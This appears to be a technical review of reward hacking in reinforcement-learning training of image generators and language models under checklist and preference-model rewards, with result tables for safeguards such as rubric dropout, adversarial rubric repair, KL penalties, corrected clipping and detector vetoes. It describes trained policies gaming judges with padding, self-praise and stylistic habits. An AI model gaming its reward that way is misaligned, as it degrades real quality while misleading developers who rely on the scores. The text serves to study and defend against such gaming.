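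In pictures, large and centred objects probably go with correct answers from the beginning, because they are easier to draw properly and easier to see. By this account, a judge's bias toward them would show up early, while a bias toward something unrelated to the prompt would take longer to appear. No one seems to have measured such odds ratios for pictures, although measuring them would require only the base model's pictures and the judge's answers.

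Exploitation also did real damage. The benchmark scores below come from the same type of task as the training.

| Reward during training | Instruction following | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a certain layout | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for blessings | – | 43.2 |

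In four of the six runs, the policy ended up worse than the model it started from. In the other two, it improved slightly but missed most of the gain that the ordinary score would have brought. A developer who compared those two policies only with the base model would have concluded that training had worked.

The planted bonus is large, since the study counts an ordinary score above 0.5 as success. The experiment therefore shows that policies find and exploit strong biases, but not how common such biases are in real judges.

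### Why rewarding presence invites excess

A stronger judge solves only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their medical model with a strong judge, so false passes were relatively rare. They then had the panel compare each of its answers with the base model's, both with and without the criteria. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the criteria, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it didn't.

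On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's rating rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its rating for overall quality fell by 1.02. Length bias is unlikely to explain the lower ratings, because language-model judges are known to favour longer answers, and this bias would have helped the trained model.

The likely cause is that the criteria give far more weight to including content than to avoiding errors. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% to criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of satisfied criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5% among those that reward content and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% among those that penalise errors or unwanted content.

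The imbalance is hard to avoid because a list can include the facts a good answer should contain, but not all the ways it can go wrong. If adding a paragraph gives the policy a small chance of satisfying one more criterion and almost no chance of failing another, it raises the expected reward, even when most of the paragraph is padding. This works even though the judge applies the list correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and nobody has yet retrained the model with rebalanced weights to see whether the excess disappears.

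A checklist benchmark is a poor check on a checklist reward, even if different people wrote the two, because it can share the reward's flaw. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end. But 76% of HealthBench's weight also rewards presence, and judges without the criteria again preferred the base model.

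Checklists for pictures are similarly lopsided. Ban and colleagues' training prompts come with about 182,000 questions about requested content and 26,000 about what should be absent. If every question counted equally, the second group would make up an eighth of the total. (They score the two groups separately, which avoids this.)

The pressure to include more should have a limit in pictures that it lacks in text, though, because a picture has a fixed frame and every added object takes space from something else. Too many additions would make the requested objects harder to recognise and lower the score. This may be why the known examples involve one toy horse, or large objects in the centre, and not scenes crammed with objects.

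### Dropping criteria at random

One remedy is to keep changing the target. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. With m_k equal to 1 if criterion k stays and 0 if it goes, w_k for its weight and s_k for the judge's answer, the reward is

R = Σ m_k w_k s_k / Σ m_k w_k

All answers to the same prompt in one step are scored on the same reduced list of questions so that GRPO can compare them fairly. The judge still answers every question in a single call, so the method requires no extra judging.

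When criteria are dropped, a trick that satisfies only one of them should no longer be rewarded at every step, while a generally better answer should still score well on almost any selection. Yang, Guo and colleagues present this as the motivation for the method, not as a proven mechanism. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, similarly describe the gaming of rubrics as overfitting to a single brittle set of criteria. But ignoring the division by the group's spread, dropping criteria changes the scale of the average update and not its direction. It mainly adds noise, which is greatest for answers that owe their lead to one criterion.

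They trained language models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they graded the models on questions from other datasets with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The late scores below are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and subject | Best score, no dropout | Late score, no dropout | Late score, 30% dropped | Late score, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
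| 8 billion, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the late score in 11 of the 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. But it only slowed the decline. Without dropout, the largest model's science score fell 21.5 points from its peak, compared with 18.0 points with 30% dropped and 16.4 with 50% dropped.

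In every row, the best score without dropout is also higher than either late score with it, so stopping the ordinary run at the right moment would have worked better than using dropout and continuing to train. Choosing the best of many checkpoints inflates the best score a little, but not enough to explain the 10-point gap in the second row. Dropout is therefore most useful as a safeguard for developers who can't tell when to stop training.

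Randomly removing criteria has less effect when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria measure much the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which raised the stronger judge's score further.

Applying this method to images would take some care. Dropout would cut RubricRL's ten yes-or-no items to five, so scores would move in steps of 0.2 and more groups would have tied scores, which give the policy no training signal. If some questions depend on others, the judge should answer them all, and the dependencies should be applied before any questions are dropped, so that a missing object still earns no credit for its colour. Dropout also can't help with anything the full list omits. The stronger judge in these experiments also graded answers against criteria,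 so the results don't show whether people would have liked the answers better.

### Attacking the list before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find the gaps in a list of criteria before a policy can exploit them. Their method, RubricArmor, alternates between attack and repair for up to seven rounds. In the attack, a language model writes a bad answer meant to satisfy every criterion. The attack succeeds if the usual judge gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious defect. In the repair, a language model revises the list. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact.

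One of their examples is a question about the capital of France. The original list checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired list also checks where the answer places Paris.

RubricArmor tested its lists of criteria on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Its lists gave the better answer the higher score in 77.1% of cases, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for lists from the best competing method and 70.1% for lists that a model wrote in one go. Much of the gain came from the attacks, in which the model wrote sample answers meant to exploit the list. When it wrote sample answers without trying to exploit the list, the result was 72.8%.

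Accuracy on ready-made pairs is weak evidence about training, as HPSv3 showed for images. More relevantly, policies trained on RubricArmor's lists did best in 13 of 15 settings across three language models. The attacks are meant to keep rewards reliable for longer, but this result measures only the quality of the final policies.

The attack is the harder step for pictures because an image generator, unlike a language model, can't easily produce a flawed answer on request. The picture would have to pass 18 questions and be bad in some other way. Developers could instead edit good pictures, for example by bending a racket or adding a stranger to the background, and see whether the score drops. They could also reuse high-scoring failures from an earlier run. Ban and colleagues' audit did something similar by hand, but only after they had trained a model with the faults.

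### Running these experiments on pictures

A developer could calculate the exploitation rate for an image generator fairly easily. The calculation needs pictures from the same prompts and random seeds at regular checkpoints, and answers about them from the training judge and several stronger judges. Without fixed seeds, an item could change from fail to pass because the new picture happens to show something else. None of the image studies discussed so far reports the rate, so there is no image result to compare with the rise from 39% to 65%, and no way to tell whether a judge that agrees with people on 93% of answers is good enough.

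The self-internalization gap is less certain to transfer. An autoregressive generator assigns a probability to every image token, so the gap can be calculated. But the method assumes that the policy does better when it can see the criteria, and an image generator may not make much use of 18 questions added to its prompt.

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) tests whether image models pick up habits from what it calls a sunset critic. Another vision-language model answers four yes-or-no questions about each test image to detect visual styles that the prompt did not request. The image models learn from a critic's corrections rather than by raising a checklist score with GRPO.

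Adapting CHERRL to images would take few changes. A developer could add a fixed bonus for sunsets to an ordinary checklist score, then record when sunsets start to appear in pictures of kitchens and office corridors. Repeating the test with a preference model instead of the checklist would show whether separate criteria delay exploitation of a known bias, and by how many training steps.

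## Safeguards during training

A model can game a reward only if the reward is flawed and training optimizes it far enough for the flaws to matter. One view is that the main problem is too much optimization, so a developer could keep an imperfect reward and limit how far the policy moves from the base model. This limit applies equally to composite rewards and checklists. Other safeguards change the reward itself, by adding a missing check or combining its parts differently.

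### The KL penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards (GenEval, lettering and PickScore), each with and without a KL penalty. They set the penalty's weight β to 0.04 for GenEval and lettering and 0.01 for PickScore, which kept the trained model's distance from the base model small and nearly constant. They measured each reward on its own test prompts, and measured image quality on DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts. Before training, the model scored 0.63 on GenEval, 0.59 on lettering and 21.72 on PickScore.

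| Run | Training reward | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Lettering, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Lettering, with penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
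| PickScore, with penalty | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

The two GenEval runs reached the same reward but produced very different pictures. Without the penalty, DeQA fell by 1.30 and ImageReward halved, while with it DeQA fell by only 0.06 and ImageReward rose. The lettering runs followed the same pattern with smaller losses, and there the penalty lowered the reward by only 0.01.

In the PickScore runs, the policies trained with and without the penalty received similar quality scores, probably because those scorers reward much the same qualities as PickScore. But without the penalty, the pictures converged on a single style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical results. Liu and colleagues show this loss of variety in sample pictures but do not measure it.

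The penalty slows training, but Liu and colleagues argue that stopping early without it doesn't work as well. Their training curves show that a policy with a suitable penalty eventually reaches the same high reward and keeps its image quality. The table supports this but can't prove it, because the GenEval run without the penalty may have reached 0.95 well before training ended, while its images were still better than they were at the end. A fair test would compare the two runs when each first reached a given reward.

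Other tests suggest that the gains of the GenEval policy trained with the penalty generalize beyond its training prompts. On T2I-CompBench++, whose objects and relations differ substantially from those in the training prompts, its score for 2D spatial relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545 and its counting score from 0.593 to 0.675, though its texture score fell slightly. Its accuracy on prompts for five or six objects rose from 0.13 to 0.48, although it was trained on prompts for only two to four.

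The penalty also helps explain why papers disagree about Flow-GRPO. Liu and colleagues report very little gaming, while *GRPO-Guard*, which left the penalty out of its experiments, describes the method's pictures as unusable.

A KL penalty does not guarantee good results. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts still led to gaming. Ban and colleagues also list a penalty, with a weight of 0.0001 for FLUX.2 and 0.001 for Ideogram 4, but the policies they trained on a preference model alone still became less faithful to the prompt. They used a different training method, so their weights are not directly comparable with 0.04, but their results show that β needs testing for each setup.

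### Why clipping can fail

GRPO also limits each update by clipping. It compares the probability of a denoising step under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that made the picture:

r = p_new(step) / p_old(step)

There is no further gain from raising r above 1 + ε for a picture that scored above its group's average, or from lowering r below 1 − ε for one that scored below it. The limits should therefore restrain updates in both directions.

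*GRPO-Guard* found that the upper limit never took effect in Flow-GRPO. Each denoising step draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution. Let s be the spread of that distribution, n the random noise in the draw and Δμ the distance that the update moved the centre. Then

log r = −‖Δμ‖² / (2s²) − Δμ · n / s

The second term averages zero, but the first is never positive, so log r is below zero on average. If a = ‖Δμ‖ / s is the size of the move relative to the noise, log r has mean −a²/2 and standard deviation a. This means r is above 1 in about 46% of draws when a is 0.2, but in only about 2% when a is 4. An image has thousands of values, so small changes to each can add up to a large move.

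Steps from high-scoring pictures therefore rarely reach the upper limit, even after a large update. *GRPO-Guard* measured how often each limit applied and found that the upper one never did, at any denoising step. The lower limit applied often, but only at the last step. Clipping therefore restrained updates away from low-scoring pictures but not updates towards high-scoring ones, including those the scorer overrated.

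The paper presents this as a difference between image generators and language models. However, the average of log r is negative whenever two distributions differ, including distributions over words. The problem seems more likely to come from the size of the shift and how much it varies between denoising steps.

The correction adds the missing amount back and removes the effect of the noise level:

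log r̂ = s × (log r + ‖Δμ‖² / (2s²)) = −Δμ · n

The corrected value is centred on zero, so both the upper and lower limits can take effect. *GRPO-Guard* also reweights the denoising steps. In Flow-GRPO, the size of the gradient varied about twentyfold between steps and was largest at the late, low-noise ones. Reweighting reduced the variation to about 2.5-fold, so no single step dominates the update.

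The table compares runs with and without these changes. The gold score is the average of three quality scores relative to the base model, which scores 1.

| Generator and method | Training reward | Final reward, original → corrected | Gold score, original → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.84 → 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | Lettering | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.99 |
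| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 23.1 → 23.3 | 1.16 → 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.88 → 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | Lettering | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.96 → 1.02 |

The gold score improved in all five cases with almost no change in the reward. People who compared 100 pairs of pictures also clearly preferred the corrected method for image quality and overall quality. The corrected runs used a lower learning rate than the original ones, a third as high on Stable Diffusion. The lower rate may have contributed to these gains, although both versions reached similar rewards in the same number of steps.

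In separate tests on the lettering reward, correcting the average alone prevented much of the fall in the gold score. Evening out the spread between steps helped further but slowed the rise in reward. Weighting the steps as TempFlow-GRPO does made the reward rise faster, but the gold score also collapsed sooner. This fits the view that optimizing a score harder makes gaming start earlier.

Neither paper compares the clipping correction with a KL penalty. In Liu and colleagues' GenEval run with the penalty, ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 1.03, while with corrected clipping on GenEval it fell from 1.06 to 0.87. The penalty seems to have preserved quality better, though the comparison is rough because the two papers used different prompts for this score. The correction avoids the penalty's slower training, and a developer could try both together.

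Both methods limit how the policy changes but add no information to the reward, so they can't discourage defects that the scorer misses. Dropping criteria at random has the same limitation. *GRPO-Guard* acknowledges that it can't remove gaming caused by the reward model itself and suggests larger reward models as a next step. Size alone is unlikely to be enough, since Ban and colleagues' preference model had 27 billion parameters and the policy still learned to exploit it.

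### Adding an artifact detector

Hong and colleagues added the check that all their rewards lacked. The artifact detector needed no retraining, because they tuned only the wording of its question. Tuning began with a plain question about whether anything in the picture looked unrealistic. In each round, the method looked at pictures that the model had classified wrongly, worked out what was wrong with the wording and wrote new versions. It kept the versions with the highest average of

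y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

where p is the model's probability of answering that there is an artifact, and y is 1 if the label says there is one and 0 otherwise. This penalises confident mistakes heavily. For a picture with an artifact, a p of 0.9 scores −0.11 and a p of 0.1 scores −2.30. The tuned question directs the model to irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells it to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

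They then trained Janus-Pro on five rewards, with and without the detector. The fifth, from the earlier project T2I-R1, combines HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a model that answers questions about the picture. The table shows GPT-4o's grades on WISE, first without the detector and then with it.

| Reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
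| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |
| T2I-R1 mixture | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.568 → 0.520 | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.673 → 0.600 |

Realism rose in all ten comparisons, and consistency with the prompt rose in nine. Realism rose most for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on HPS, where adding the detector moved it from below the base model's level to above it.

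Aesthetics scores fell in all six comparisons where the reward included HPS, but in only one of the other four. The detector therefore seems to have counteracted the strong colours that HPS favours. The fall may not reflect a real loss of quality, since GPT-4o may have scored the saturated pictures too highly. Even then, both models trained on HPS and the detector scored higher for aesthetics than their base models.

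The 1-billion-parameter model also made small gains with each of the five rewards on a second benchmark, which is graded by two fine-tuned models. With HPS, for example, its total score rose from 0.931 to 0.955.

All these grades come from models, and Hong and colleagues don't report how often people found artifacts in the final pictures. The detector rated the defective picture better in almost a fifth of the paired tests, so longer training could exploit its errors too. Repeating the paired test on pictures from the trained policy would show whether the detector is less accurate on them.

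Ban and colleagues added a missing check of another kind when training damaged Ideogram 4's lettering. A vision-language model transcribes the text in the picture without seeing the prompt, so it can't fill in the words it expects to find. Each piece of requested text then gets

score = 0.5 × exact match + 0.3 × similarity + 0.2 × share of words found

If a poster should contain "OPEN DAY" but the transcription is "OPEN DAV", there is no exact match, but seven of the eight characters (counting the space) and one of the two words are correct. The score is 0.3 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.36. The reward applies only to prompts that request text. It has no term for letter size, so it would not prevent oversized lettering by itself. All the Ideogram 4 runs used this reward, so its separate effect is unknown.

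### Combining scores with different scales

Each added check creates another score to combine with the rest. Ban and colleagues follow group reward-decoupled normalization (GDPO), normalising each score separately before adding it. They use that score's mean and standard deviation across the whole batch, which contains pictures for many prompts. The total reward is the sum of the normalised scores for preference, faithfulness and constraints, each with a weight of 1.

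Normalising also changes how much each score counts. Suppose preference scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 and faithfulness scores have one of 0.2. A picture is 0.02 above average in preference and 0.2 below average in faithfulness. A plain sum puts it 0.18 below average, but dividing each difference by its standard deviation puts it above average, at 2 − 1 = +1. Normalising prevents the score with the widest range from dominating, but it can increase the influence of the score a developer trusts least.

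There is little evidence that normalisation matters much. Ban and colleagues say that a naive weighted average works less well, but they don't test normalisation separately. *Arena-T2I Hard* tested it directly and found almost no difference.

A less noticeable part of their method may help more. After adding the scores, they compute each picture's advantage as

A = (R − group average) / standard deviation of R over the batch

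Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch means that nearly identical pictures barely affect the update. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, which turns tiny gaps into full-size updates. For example, if four pictures for one prompt have total rewards of 0.31, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.29, in a batch whose standard deviation is 1.5, the best picture's advantage is about 0.007 under batch normalisation and 1.22 under group normalisation. Nobody seems to have tested how much batch normalisation contributes to the results.

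### Constraints only for strict prompts

Ban and colleagues apply the constraint checklist only to strict prompts, because additions can be welcome for other prompts. For example, if someone asks for a country road in an Impressionist style, adding flowers or a woman walking is a reasonable creative choice.

Applying the constraints only to strict prompts, instead of to every prompt, raised FLUX.2's win rate over the base model from 60.5% to 64.2% with Arena's preference model and from 52.0% to 58.1% with PickScore, as judged by Gemini. Under GPT-5.4, the gains were 0.6 points with Arena's model and 11.2 points with PickScore.

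Adding constraints to every prompt can be worse than leaving them out. When the reward was PickScore with the faithfulness checklist, doing so lowered the win rate from 57.7% to 52.0% under Gemini and from 53.7% to 49.9% under GPT-5.4. The constraint questions were presumably reasonable for many prompts, but the reward also applied them to prompts where users had left details open.

### Detectors as vetoes

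Ban and colleagues built detectors for the two habits from their failure audit, garbled lettering and unwanted photorealism. These detectors cancel any benefit that a faulty picture gets from the preference model. Let v be 1 if a detector that applies to the prompt finds a fault, and 0 otherwise. With z for the normalised preference score, the new preference score is

z′ = z − v × max(z, 0)

Suppose a picture of a café table has garbled letters on a napkin. Its preference score is +1.8 and its faithfulness score is +0.3, and the prompt is not strict, so the constraint score does not count. Without the detector, its total would be 2.1. The detector sets v to 1, so the preference score becomes 1.8 − 1.8 = 0 and the total falls to 0.3. A preference score of −0.5 would have stayed the same. Without the garbled letters, the same picture would keep its total of 2.1 but get no bonus for being clean.

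The veto also limits the harm from a false alarm, since a wrongly flagged picture can lose only its advantage in preference. However, the same Qwen3.6-27B model answers the checklist questions and runs the detectors, so both may miss a fault that the model can't detect.

A simpler design would add the detector's verdict to the reward as another normalised score. Ban and colleagues avoid this because it gives the policy a new target to exploit. Adding the verdict could also penalise rare faults very heavily. If a tenth of the pictures in a batch have the fault, their normalised score is −3 and the rest get +0.33. The café picture's score would fall from 2.1 to −0.9, and all the clean pictures would get a small bonus, even the dull ones.

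The table gives percentage win rates over the base FLUX.2 model. All runs also used the preference reward, the faithfulness checklist and the constraints on strict prompts.

| Use of the detectors | Arena's model, Gemini | PickScore, Gemini | Arena's model, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 61.1 |
| Added as a reward | 52.6 | 41.9 | 47.3 | 41.1 |
| Veto on every prompt | 55.9 | 57.0 | 50.0 | 55.2 |
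| Veto only where the fault applies | 63.5 | 57.1 | 56.7 | 58.5 |

Adding the detectors as a reward lowered the win rate by 9 to 20 points compared with using no detectors. Vetoes avoided most of that loss. Restricting the vetoes to prompts where the fault applies helped a lot with Arena's model, presumably because photorealism is a fault only when the user wanted something else.

But even the best version of the veto did not clearly beat training without detectors. It was slightly worse in three of the four comparisons and slightly better in one. Ban and colleagues don't report how often the two faults occurred after training, so the vetoes may have made them rarer while making something else worse. The results show some signs of this trade-off. Clean lettering accounted for 9% of the veto model's wins and 3% of the other model's, and faithfulness for 16% and 9%, respectively. The model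 trained without detectors was relatively strong in composition and style, even though one of the detectors was meant to protect style.

### Averaging two models

Since the two models lost on mostly different prompts, Ban and colleagues combined them. Both runs had left the base model's weights frozen and trained a small set of changes to them, Δ₁ and Δ₂. The combined model uses the average:

Δ = ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂

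Combining the two models takes no further training, and the combined model takes no more compute to run than either original. With Arena's preference model, it won 66.0% of comparisons with the base model with Gemini as the judge, compared with 64.2% and 63.5% for the two originals. With PickScore, it won 62.6%, compared with 58.1% and 57.1%.

The averaged model beat both originals with both preference models and both judges, though some of these gains are within the margin of error. It also beat them when the models were trained with PickScore on 1,000 prompts instead of 10,000. Averaging two checkpoints from a single veto run worked less well, at 64.4% with Arena's model and 56.1% with PickScore under Gemini. Combining models trained on different rewards therefore seems to help more than averaging itself.

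The evidence that averaging repairs particular failures is weaker. The combined model won on 56.0% of the prompts where only the first model had lost and on 39.7% of those where only the second had lost. Some improvement is likely on any prompts chosen because a model did badly on them, since bad results are partly due to chance. The combined model scored 12 points above the first on Arena's leaderboard, a difference smaller than the margin of error.

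### Changes to the prompts and the preference model

Filtering the training prompts can also slow the decline. Ban and colleagues removed prompts that were very short, depended on an obscure name or referred to a picture the generator couldn't see. In an early comparison under the same reward, a policy trained on 100,000 unfiltered prompts deteriorated much faster than one trained on 10,000 filtered prompts and ended with a win rate 3.6 points lower. A vague prompt contains little that a checklist can test, so the preference model may determine more of the update.

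Arena's preference model was also trained on pictures with small random changes in brightness, contrast and saturation and some added noise, to make its scores depend less on such details. This is a sensible precaution against the glossy colours that earlier preference models encouraged, but it wasn't compared with a model trained on unaltered pictures, and an image generator trained with it as the reward still added generic decoration.

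### Dropping a reward that goes wrong

Another safeguard is to remove a failing score partway through training. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, GPT-4o inspects sample pictures at regular intervals for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, the method removes the responsible score and returns to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases, and the inspections made up 0.4% of the training cost.

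The method also replaces the weighted sum with a target for each prompt. Before training, the generator makes 50 pictures for the prompt, and each gets a score on every reward. One picture dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. For example, a picture with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 dominates one with 0.7 and 0.6. If the second picture instead has scores of 0.6 and 0.9, neither dominates the other. The pictures that no other picture dominates form the Pareto frontier. Training moves the scores of weaker pictures towards this frontier, using a calculation called optimal transport to match each picture with nearby targets.

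The paper started with four scores: CLIP, HPS, HP (a newer measure of human preference) and ICT (a newer measure of fit to the prompt). It dropped CLIP and HPS based on GPT-4o's inspections, then continued training on the other two with targets updated from new pictures. After training, 17.1% of pictures beat the base model's on all four scores, compared with 12.4% to 13.4% for four weighted mixtures. Another 2.4% were worse on all four, compared with 2.6% to 3.7% for the mixtures.

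Human judges preferred the method's pictures to the base model's in 76.3% of comparisons, to those of a four-score mixture in 79.6% and to those of a model trained on HP alone in 61.3%. By the calculation used earlier for Arena's votes, the model trained on HP alone would win about 67% of comparisons with the base model, and the mixture would win about 45%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using a better score, and less of it from the frontier. The percentages all match whole numbers of wins out of 93, which suggests fewer comparisons than the study's 300 prompts would imply and a margin of error of about 10 points.

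These experiments trained the generator directly on the scorers' gradients, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. But the inspections would be easy to add to GRPO because they need only sample pictures and saved checkpoints.

### Choosing a safeguard

The best safeguard depends on which fault appears during monitoring. Win rates in the table are from Gemini and use Arena's preference model unless stated otherwise.

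| Problem | Safeguard to try | Evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality falls as a GenEval or lettering reward rises | KL penalty | At the same GenEval score, DeQA was 4.01 with it and 2.77 without | Longer training, and a weight that needs tuning |
| Different seeds give nearly the same picture | KL penalty and a measure of variety | Sample pictures only | No published figure for the effect |
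| The upper clipping limit never applies | Corrected clipping | Gold score rose from 0.88 to 0.99 on lettering | Does not correct the scorer's errors |
| Artifacts persist whatever the reward | Artifact detector | Realism rose from 0.452 to 0.576 with HPS on the 1B model | The detector makes errors that training could exploit |
| One score dominates because of its scale | Separate normalisation | Won 51.3% against a plain sum in *Arena-T2I Hard* | A gain in one score can still offset a loss in another |
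| The policy adds things nobody requested | Constraints on strict prompts only | 64.2%, compared with 60.5% on all prompts | Depends on labelling the prompts correctly |
| An audit finds a recurring fault | Detector as a veto | 63.5%, compared with 52.6% as an added reward | No clear gain over using no detector (64.2%) |
| Two trained models fail on different prompts | Average their weights | 66.0%, compared with 64.2% and 63.5% | Requires two training runs |
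| One score in a mixture starts to fail | Remove it and return to an earlier checkpoint | People preferred the full method to the base model in 76.3% of comparisons | Not tested with reinforcement learning |
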